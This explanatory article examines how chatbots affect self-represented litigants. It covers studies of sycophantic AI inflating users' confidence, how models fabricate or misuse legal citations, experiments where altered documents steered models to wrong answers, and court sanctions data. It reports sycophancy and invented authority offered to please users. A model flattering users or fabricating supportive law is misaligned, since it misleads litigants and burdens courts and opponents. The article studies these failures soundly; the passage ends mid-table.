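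Some details of the design may have raised the model's ratings. Three of its 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the guessing experiment. Its answers were also shorter on average and used more complex language, which readers may have taken for expertise. Neither lawyers nor modern chatbots usually give advice in a single paragraph, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Participants were judging advice on other people's problems, so the ratings measure trust in a short text and don't measure how people see their own chances.

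### More accurate, and more overconfident

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when people see a model's answer. People answered a reasoning question and estimated the probability that they were right. Some then saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and others saw the answer together with the model's stated confidence. A control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their answer and estimate.

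Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence by more. Overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points among people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 among those who also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

Almost all of the change in accuracy and overconfidence came from people who had been unsure of their first answer. Their accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the advice gave only an answer and by 11.9 when it also gave a confidence rating, while their overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points. Neither measure changed much for people who had been sure. If the same is true of legal questions, unsure litigants will get the most help from a chatbot but also the most unjustified certainty, and those who are already convinced may not change their minds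 even if the chatbot is right. But these were general reasoning questions with a definite answer and no personal stake, so the effect could be quite different in size in a real dispute.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts, which are closer to a legal dispute than reasoning questions are. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict, in the position of someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

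Afterward, participants rated how much they believed they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed these ratings compared with the non-sycophantic one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
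| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but one conversation still made a noticeable difference. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI mattered. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. An exploratory analysis found that those replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This would matter in a lawsuit, where the other person can answer.

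*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary version of GPT-4o, a version that affirmed their views or a version that challenged them, while a control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy. People considered these chatbots unbiased and the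 challenging ones highly biased.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and the validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore leave a litigant overconfident without complimenting them, if it listed the rules in their favor and omitted the defenses, as some of the memos in DLawBench did.

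However, ordinary chatbots may do less harm than these results suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, rather than with no chatbot. They also note that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified models had no effect on political attitudes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a group with no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give away, after first saying which way they were leaning. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they did without it, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices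 vary). A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker moderating effect, but it still did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot did. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the accompanying information. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did. Participants also became more accurate on questions that had a right answer, but they became more confident that they had made the best decision both on those questions and on matters of preference.

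The experiment's result seriously challenges the idea that sycophantic advice always entrenches people in their views. It applies less well to lawsuits, because everyone in the experiment read the same neutral description of the problem. A chatbot that has heard only the litigant's account may not know the facts that count against that account. People in their first lawsuit also have little experience judging how much to discount a chatbot's legal opinion, even if they use chatbots every day for other things.

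In a long dispute, a user's confidence could also reinforce itself. In the six-model tests described earlier, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) generally found more sycophancy when the user sounded more certain. The effect was strongest when the user's view was phrased as a command. With a tentative command, Llama 4 Scout was about twice as likely to prefer an answer when the user pushed toward it as when the user pushed away. With a confident command, it was nearly 70 times as likely. Claude Haiku, another of the six models, was an exception on debate questions, where it pushed back against confident users. A litigant who leaves one conversation feeling surer may therefore write the next message in a way that gets more agreement, though nobody has followed real users to see whether this happens.

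### What makes people doubt a wrong answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features of chatbot answers that help people reject the wrong ones. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants tended to trust longer explanations, look for sources and become suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself.

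The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Its answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

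This is a problem for legal chatbots because they mostly provide explanations. A fluent account of why an agreement is void may persuade a user without helping them judge whether it is. Sources are more useful, but people given either sources or an explanation felt more confident in their answers and were less inclined to ask follow-up questions. A user who follows a link to a real statute can also miss an exception in a different one. The experiment measured reliance on factual answers, which are much easier to check than an opinion about who should win.

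People may also learn to check only after a bad experience. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students alongside their test of chatbots. Students who had come across invented cases several times gave themselves an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how often they checked citations, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. The survey was not a random sample, and careful students may notice more fakes. But if experience does teach people to check, a litigant with a single case may learn too late.

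### How high expectations can sink a settlement

Inflated confidence becomes expensive when it changes a decision. For a plaintiff, the average financial value of continuing a case is roughly:

chance of winning × amount won − cost of continuing

In a hypothetical case, a plaintiff would receive $20,000 if she won and would spend $2,000 on fees and lost wages, win or lose. Her real chance of winning is 30%, so continuing is worth 0.30 × $20,000 − $2,000, or $4,000 on average, and a settlement offer of $6,000 is better. If a chatbot has persuaded her that her chance is 60%, continuing seems to be worth $10,000, and the same offer seems too low. Refusing it leaves her $2,000 worse off on average, with a 70% chance of receiving nothing and still having $2,000 in costs.

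The defendant may be unable to save the deal by offering more. If he also puts her chance at 30% and would spend $3,000 on his own defense, he expects the case to cost him $9,000. Any payment between $4,000 and $9,000 would leave both of them better off than continuing the case, but she will not take less than $10,000.

Not every increase in confidence would have this result. At an offer of $6,000, she should refuse only if her chance is above 40%, because 0.40 × $20,000 − $2,000 is $6,000. The average increases in overconfidence that Sun and colleagues measured, 4.2 and 7.6 points, would raise her estimate to about 34% or 38%, and she would still accept. The 14.1-point increase among people who had been unsure would raise it to about 44%, and she would refuse. Their questions were not about lawsuits, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. It suggests a modest boost matters mainly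 to people who are already close to refusing.

Overestimating the amount can do as much damage as overestimating the odds. If the plaintiff correctly put her chance at 30% but thought the claim was worth $50,000, she would value it at $13,000. Michelle Kim (2026), in *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, relays an account by Allison Goddard, an American federal magistrate judge, of a plaintiff who demanded $700,000. This is a single anecdote, and the plaintiff might have demanded as much without a chatbot, since people overvalued their claims long before chatbots existed.

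Raising a user's confidence can also help. Suppose the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, but she is frightened of court and thinks it is 30%. A chatbot that corrects her keeps her from accepting $6,000 for a claim worth $10,000. Many people sued over debts never respond, and some of them probably have a good defense but too little confidence in it.

### Evidence from real litigants

No experiment appears to have given chatbot advice to actual litigants and measured how they rated their chances of winning or responded to a settlement offer. The claim that sycophantic advice leads litigants to reject settlements is therefore an inference from experiments on other people making other decisions. A direct test could ask litigants to estimate their odds before and after consulting a chatbot, then compare their answers with independent lawyers' estimates. It would also need a group that received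 no chatbot advice, since people may grow more confident just by spending time on their case.

The closest evidence from real disputes is *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal help. Posters reported good outcomes in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 26% of those where the opponent had one. When posters described incorrect or invented legal information, 15% reported a good outcome and 10% a bad one. Nobody verified these accounts, and people who write about their cases online may not be typical. The accounts also don't show how likely the posters had thought these outcomes were. The lower success against lawyers could be due to the lawyers' skill, stronger opponents or harder cases.

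Court records cannot fill this gap because they do not show what litigants believed. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyzed federal complaints, including some with text that a detector marked as probably AI-written. It suggests that overconfidence, possibly reinforced by sycophancy, may lead people to file weak cases without realizing it, but it did not measure anyone's confidence. Lou and Shin argue that laypeople are unlikely to notice when an answer builds on their own legal mistake. This is plausible, but they did not measure it either.

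Some litigants find ways to keep a chatbot from flattering them. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* retells an NBC News story about Staci Dennett, who owns a home fitness business in New Mexico and used AI to negotiate a settlement over an unpaid debt. She told ChatGPT to tear her arguments apart. News stories favor people who did well, so her success does not show that the method generally works. But she was asking for the other side's case, which a one-sided answer leaves out.

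## How invented and misused law reaches the judge

A litigant who feels sure of winning still has to cite law to the judge. In American and English courts, much of that law consists of earlier decisions, and a chatbot can list several in seconds. Its answers may include fabricated authority, meaning cases, quotations or statutes that do not exist. They may also lead to misused authority, meaning real law that the filing cites for something it does not say, or law no longer in force. Judges and researchers often call both "hallucinations". The distinction matters because anyone can look up whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports an argument requires reading and understanding the decision.

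### How a chatbot produces a case that does not exist

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot that has no search tool for a decision against a landlord who kept a deposit. The model has learned from many thousands of citations what one looks like, and it writes a new one piece by piece:

1. It writes a plausible surname, then "v.", then something that sounds like a property company.
2. It adds a volume number, the abbreviation for a series of published decisions, and a page number.
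3. It adds a court and a year that fit the tenant's state, and a sentence reporting that the tenant won.

Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, and at no point does the model look the case up. If the case is famous, the correct numbers appear so often in the training text that they are far more likely than any others. If it is obscure, many numbers are about equally likely, and the result may combine parts of several real citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Volume 995 of that series does have a case at page 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

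Chatbots usually add some randomness when they choose words, but this is not the main cause of invented law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) generally turned the randomness off, so that each model gave its most likely answer. They asked four models direct questions about randomly chosen American federal cases, and error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those models and their error rates are long out of date, but the pattern of errors is probably more durable. The models did better on well-known cases and prominent courts, whereas self-represented litigants often need lesser-known cases, such as a ruling on deposits from one state's lower courts.

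### Asking for "cases that support me"

A user who asks for "cases that support me" assumes that such cases exist. Sometimes the correct answer is that no court has accepted the argument. But a list of cases follows more naturally from the request, and training has already made agreeable answers more common. If the model has no real decision in the user's favor to draw on, the easiest way to complete the list is to make up a decision that looks real.

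Dahl and colleagues found that models often accepted false legal premises in a question. They also mention a dissent that ChatGPT invented for Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case, although she voted with the majority. In DLawBench's simulated consultations, Zhang and colleagues saw models invent support for a theory that favored the client. Neither study measured whether asking for supportive cases makes models invent more of them. To find out, researchers would have to ask for supportive cases and for cases on both sides, using the same facts, and count the invented cases in each list. Until someone does, it is reasonable to infer that asking for supportive cases adds risk, but we don't know how much.

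### Why search helps less with misused law

A chatbot with a search tool can copy a citation from a page it finds, so the case will usually exist. It still has to work out what the court decided, whether the facts are close enough to the user's, and whether a later court or legislature has changed the law. The passage it retrieves might come from a dissent, or from the judge's summary of a losing argument.

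According to the court's order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the Defense Department's lawyer cited page 201 of a real decision, *Ohio Valley*, as support for the idea that speculating more documents "may exist" does not justify adding to the record. Neither the idea nor the words "may exist" appear in the decision. The citation therefore combined a fabricated quotation with a misused case, and checking only whether *Ohio Valley* exists would reveal neither problem.

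A search may also return the wrong version of a statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes the case of a Thai woman who died leaving no spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. The legislature added them in 2015. A model given today's text answered that the sister could inherit, but it answered correctly when given the text in force at the time. About half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed. For the 13 models in this part of the study, the average drop in score was modest, at 0.25 points out of 10 for amended law and 0.79 for repealed law, but these averages include cases like the sister's, where the amendment reverses the answer.

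### How often current models get it wrong

Liu and colleagues' figures are the most relevant to American litigants because they tested the models that free ChatGPT users received by default. They gave eight of these models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents, modeled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

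If errors were independent, a filing with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one fake at a rate of 6.57%, and about a 12% chance at 1.23%. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous, which makes them harder to check. Liu and colleagues counted only cases that did not exist or whose name did not match the number, so their rates leave out misused law.

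*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that models misused real laws much more often than they invented them. The study put questions to 15 models without internet access and used one of them, GPT-5.4, to classify 5,140 references to numbered laws in the answers. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to real laws that did not support the claim, and 1.6% were to laws that did not exist. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% correct, though it was classifying its own references. A legal team checked a sample and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation.

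The Colombian ratio probably would not hold for American cases. A statute's articles are numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses an article number will often hit a real article on another subject, whereas a guessed case name rarely matches a real case. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), built from 1,000 American judicial opinions, found that models without search had great difficulty recalling exact case citations.

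Search usually improves the answers but doesn't make them reliable. In the November 2026 results from Akarajaradwong and colleagues, 27 of 33 models scored higher on Thai law with a search tool, but six scored lower. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports that commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was better than GPT-4 but well short of what some vendors had promised. Those tools may have improved since.

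A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, was more favorable. It tested ChatGPT, three specialized legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products were more accurate than the lawyers. The questions were the kind that arise in private practice, so the result is weak evidence of how the products would handle a layperson's muddled account. But it does suggest that a litigant with a good question and a search tool can now get research they once could not have gotten.

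### When the false law is in the document

A chatbot that searches for information depends on the sources it finds. *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, presented at the ACL conference on language technology in 2026, tested what happens when those sources are wrong. It used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Seven models answered each question once from memory, once with the true documents and once with documents that a model had altered. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between two provisions, and pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to discount a document that looked misleading.

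| Model | From memory | True documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. Six of the seven models scored lower than that with altered documents, so the false text was steering them to particular wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell to the 35.7% mentioned earlier when only a fifth of the passages were false.

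The paper's term for this is "citation sycophancy", but yielding to a document is different from yielding to a user. A chatbot should usually follow a statute over its own memory, as the gains in the middle column show, and a lawyer handed a well-forged regulation might well be fooled too. The chatbot would need some way to check where a text came from and whether it is still in force, since skepticism toward the user would not solve the problem.

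The paper also presents law as especially vulnerable compared with medicine, but its figures only partly support this. The two GPT-OSS models scored above 50% on altered medical texts, far better than on altered legal texts. Four of the other five models did worse in medicine than in law. Most of the models are small, and none is a leading system from late 2026. The researchers also instructed a model to make the alterations misleading, whereas an ordinary web search is more likely to return law that is merely outdated or from the wrong state.

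### Why a litigant is unlikely to notice

A made-up citation has the right format and comes with a confident summary, so a reader cannot tell from the page that it is fake. American courts have observed that many self-represented litigants do not know a chatbot can invent cases. Checking whether an answer is relevant does not help either, because across the 11,055 written answers in the Colombian study, how well an answer addressed the question had almost no relation to whether it was correct.

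Checking an answer with a second chatbot may not catch an error, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the Colombian study, on average 87% of the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Looking up the case is much better. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool on CourtListener, a public database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. A user pastes in a citation and sees the case it points to, if there is one. The tool doesn't show whether the case supports the argument, which takes careful reading to determine, or whether a later court has overturned it. Services that track later rulings require a paid subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks also cites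 research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

A genuine case can be missing from a legal database. In a test by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener's lookup could not find 132 genuine citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. For the same reason, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns against treating the share of citations missing from a database as a model's error rate. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free site CanLII has nearly all of the country's court decisions since 2001. One tribunal there said that checking a case takes only a simple search.

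AI can help check filings when it has access to case law. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked several systems to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and about one in four of its warnings were false alarms. Either system would help a litigant who then read the flagged cases, but both missed errors, so a filing could still contain some after the check.

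If the litigant misses the error, the opponent's lawyer or the judge's staff may catch it. When neither side has a lawyer, the court may be the only one to check for it.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of these cases. It had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that more than 800 of the decisions involve lawyers and most involve self-represented people, which puts the self-represented share between half and two-thirds.

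National counts are similar. Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases. Law360 Canada reports that 87 of 111 Canadian decisions on fictitious cases (78%) involved self-represented litigants.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline to better models and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Liu and colleagues concluded in June that the problem was not correcting itself, but they relied on a running total, which can only go up, and on models no newer than GPT-5.1.

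The fall may be smaller than it looks, because decisions can reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712, about 90% of it from 2025. Today's total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has probably added a couple of hundred old cases since then. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Even if invented cases are falling, misused ones, which are harder to spot, could be rising.

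The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain false law. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits errors that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or dealt with orally at a hearing. More importantly, nobody knows how many filings used AI. The 2,334 bad filings would be 2.3% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only about 0.05% of five million.

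The same gap prevents a fair comparison between lawyers and everyone else. Self-represented people may appear more often because they make more mistakes, more of them use general chatbots, or opposing lawyers check their citations more suspiciously. Lee says that his percentages do not show how the groups' error rates compare.

### Three self-represented litigants

Jack Owoc, a defendant alongside the drinks company Vital Pharmaceuticals, wanted to stop Monster Energy from collecting more money from him. In *Monster Energy Company v. Owoc* (2025), a judge in the Southern District of Florida noticed suspicious citations in his motion and reply, and read eleven of them aloud at a hearing. Owoc acknowledged that AI had generated them. He said he was in financial difficulty, had relied on free resources, and could not afford research tools to check the citations. He had since filed corrected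 versions, which he said a lawyer had reviewed.

The judge appreciated Owoc's candor but held that he had broken Rule 11, the federal rule under which anyone who files a paper vouches that its claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Monster suggested barring him from filing anything more in the case without permission, and did not ask for money. The judge considered the bar too severe for one motion and one reply. She ordered ten hours of community service and required him to state in every later filing whether he had used AI and, if so, to certify that he had checked every citation.

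Oscar Brownfield, who was suing the Oklahoma school district that employed him, accused its lawyers of knowingly making false claims and asked the court to punish them. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyers then revealed that his own AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases. They asked for $7,000 for the time they had spent on the motion. The judge fined him $500 and warned him.

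In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a Colorado federal case summarized in *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the plaintiffs cited fabricated law. The magistrate judge found their conduct unreasonable and recommended striking some of their filings and requiring a detailed certification with future ones. The judge also recommended sending them to a free clinic for self-represented litigants, the only one of these penalties that would teach them how to do legal research.

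Many people receive lighter penalties than this. Sample entries from October 2025 in Charlotin's list include self-represented litigants in Quebec and Texas who received only warnings, and one in Georgia with no penalty recorded.

### Penalties for lawyers, and the argument over leniency

Lawyers can face heavier penalties. According to Ropes & Gray, a court in Owoc's district dismissed a case over AI errors, though the plaintiff could file again. It also ordered one lawyer to pay the other side's fees and referred two to the Florida Bar. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer whom a judge removed from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered to pay up to $10,000 for fictitious citations in three filings. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning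 that quotations in his brief did not exist, he deleted the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, which cost him $2,500.

These are individual cases that attracted attention, so they cannot establish an average for either group. Dollar amounts are also a poor measure of severity. A $500 fine may hurt a school employee more than a $2,500 fine hurts a law firm's partner, and a litigant may lose the whole case if the judge strikes their response.

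The argument for leniency is partly about fault. A lawyer has training, a subscription to a research service and a professional duty to the court, while many litigants have no affordable help except a free chatbot. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many of them. Courts in Owoc's part of the country consider a person's lack of a lawyer when deciding whether a filing was reasonable. Liu and colleagues add the practical worry that if penalties rise and reliable checking stays expensive, litigants may give up on AI while better-funded opponents go on using it.

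The argument against leniency is that these mistakes cost the same whoever makes them. A *Standing Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida says that such a filing is easy to prepare but uses up court time that taxpayers fund. It warns that sanctions may apply with or without a lawyer, and may exceed what proper research would have cost. Opponents also pay. The school district says Brownfield's motion cost it $7,000. A $500 fine would cover one-fourteenth of that, even if the money went to the district. An opponent without a lawyer might lose even more by giving in because of a cited case that does not exist.

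Poverty is a weaker excuse for citing invented cases now that anyone can look up a citation for free. A short warning and a correction seem enough for a first offense, particularly where the litigant admits it, but a repeat after a warning is much harder to excuse. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that their authorities both exist and are "accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The second requirement is much harder for a layperson to meet, because it means reading a judicial opinion and understanding what it decided, which the Defense Department's lawyer failed to do with *Ohio Valley*.

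## What happens to cases drafted with AI

Invented citations are only one way an AI-assisted case can go wrong, and many such cases probably contain none. Judging whether chatbots help self-represented litigants overall requires looking at how their cases end, which two 2026 studies of American federal courts have done. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, by Shah and Levy, compared cases from before and after the release of ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, compared complaints that look AI-written with complaints that don't. Both studies found many more people suing without a lawyer, and neither found that they win more often. Neither study could observe who had used a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed to either result.

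### The rise in self-represented plaintiffs

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. From fiscal year 2005 to 2022 (federal fiscal years end in September), self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year, about 11% of the total. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, when there were 41,490 self-represented cases. Their count for 2024, 31,478, is far below the 54,675 in U.S. Courts' table, perhaps because they excluded mass litigation.

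Cohen-Sasson counted only self-represented plaintiffs, using a different federal database. Their share averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. The share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterward.

Growth may have slowed since then. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* cites a count of 29,323 self-represented cases for 2026 as of May. If that covers the first eight months of the fiscal year, the annual pace is about 44,000, not much above 2025. But the figure is third-hand, and the months it covers are unclear.

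Plaintiffs account for all of the growth in self-representation. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Shah and Levy offer a simple economic model of why AI might have this effect. A person with a possible claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or do nothing. Filing alone is worthwhile if the expected payoff outweighs the time and effort required, which a chatbot reduces. Some people who would have done nothing will therefore file, and some who would have hired a lawyer will go without one. If V is what a lawyer is worth to someone and p is the lawyer's price, the person hires the lawyer when V is at least p. If AI lowers V by an amount a, the people who switch to going without a lawyer are those for whom V was between p and p + a.

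The model predicts that self-representation will grow most in the kinds of cases where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer. To test this, the researchers split 86 categories of case by how common self-representation had been before AI. The "simple" group included civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the "complex" group included patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. This fits the model, but it is not strong evidence that AI in particular caused the rise, because anything else that made lawyers less affordable would probably have raised the share in the same categories.

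The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the growth probably came from people who would otherwise not have sued. Some clients may also have left their lawyers and been replaced by new clients.

The role of AI is easier to see in Vermont. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new filings asked the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide a delayed application. Online groups had been sharing instructions for filing these cases in Vermont, where the court is small and fast. One Reddit user, whose guide was widely read, had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a draft and then paid a lawyer $150 to review it. But the shared instructions and the choice of a fast court may have mattered as much as the chatbot. Vermont also accounts for less than half a percentage point of the national share.

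### Correcting for cases that have not finished

Many recent cases are still open, which can distort comparisons with older ones. Shah and Levy give an example in which half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. Cases filed years ago have all finished, and they average 12 months. Of the cases filed nine months ago, only the short ones have finished, and those average 6 months. A researcher who compared only finished cases would wrongly conclude that the courts had become twice as fast.

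The solution is to follow every case for the same length of time. The researchers mostly used 180 days. They dropped any case filed less than 180 days before their data ended on December 31, 2025, and for the rest they looked only at what happened in the first 180 days:

share finished = cases that ended within 180 days ÷ all cases filed at least 180 days before the data ended

A 2017 case that took two years therefore counts as unfinished, as does a 2025 case that is still open. By this measure, self-represented cases filed since late 2022 have finished about as quickly as those filed between 2015 and 2019. Windows of 90 and 365 days showed the same general pattern.

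The outcome figures cover only cases that ended within six months. Trials usually come later, so the figures would not show whether chatbots helped or hurt people at trial.

### More activity in each case

The cases take as long as before, but their dockets have more entries. A docket is the court's running list of motions, responses, orders and scheduling notices in a case. Shah and Levy counted the entries from each case's first 180 days in 54 of the 94 federal districts. The table compares the average number of entries per case before ChatGPT with the average for the second quarter of 2025, the latest quarter they could measure fully.

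| Kind of case | Entries per case before | Entries per case in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented, all | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Self-represented, simple categories | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Self-represented, complex categories | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Represented | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

The total number of entries from self-represented cases rose by 158% per court. Entries per case rose by only 38%, so the number of cases per court must have grown by about 87%. The 158% figure is for a single quarter at the end of a steep rise. The average increase over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 64%.

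A docket entry is a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling notice counts as much as a 60-page motion. The increase in represented cases suggests lawyers are using AI to write more. Still, Congress has added few federal judgeships since 1990, so each judge has more to read.

Opponents also bear some of the cost. Minh Vu, a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, says in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that her team has defended at least four disability-access cases against plaintiffs using AI, and that these were far more expensive than usual because the plaintiffs did not worry about the time or cost of continuing. (Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns legal costs of this kind.) Her account covers only a handful of cases, from the defense side, and defendants' costs may sometimes rise because plaintiffs are pursuing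 good claims they would otherwise have dropped too early.

### How the cases ended

The table shows how self-represented cases ended, among those that finished within 180 days and whose outcome Shah and Levy could classify.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | about 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | about 23% |
| Self-represented party clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
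| Self-represented party clearly won | under 1% | under 1% |

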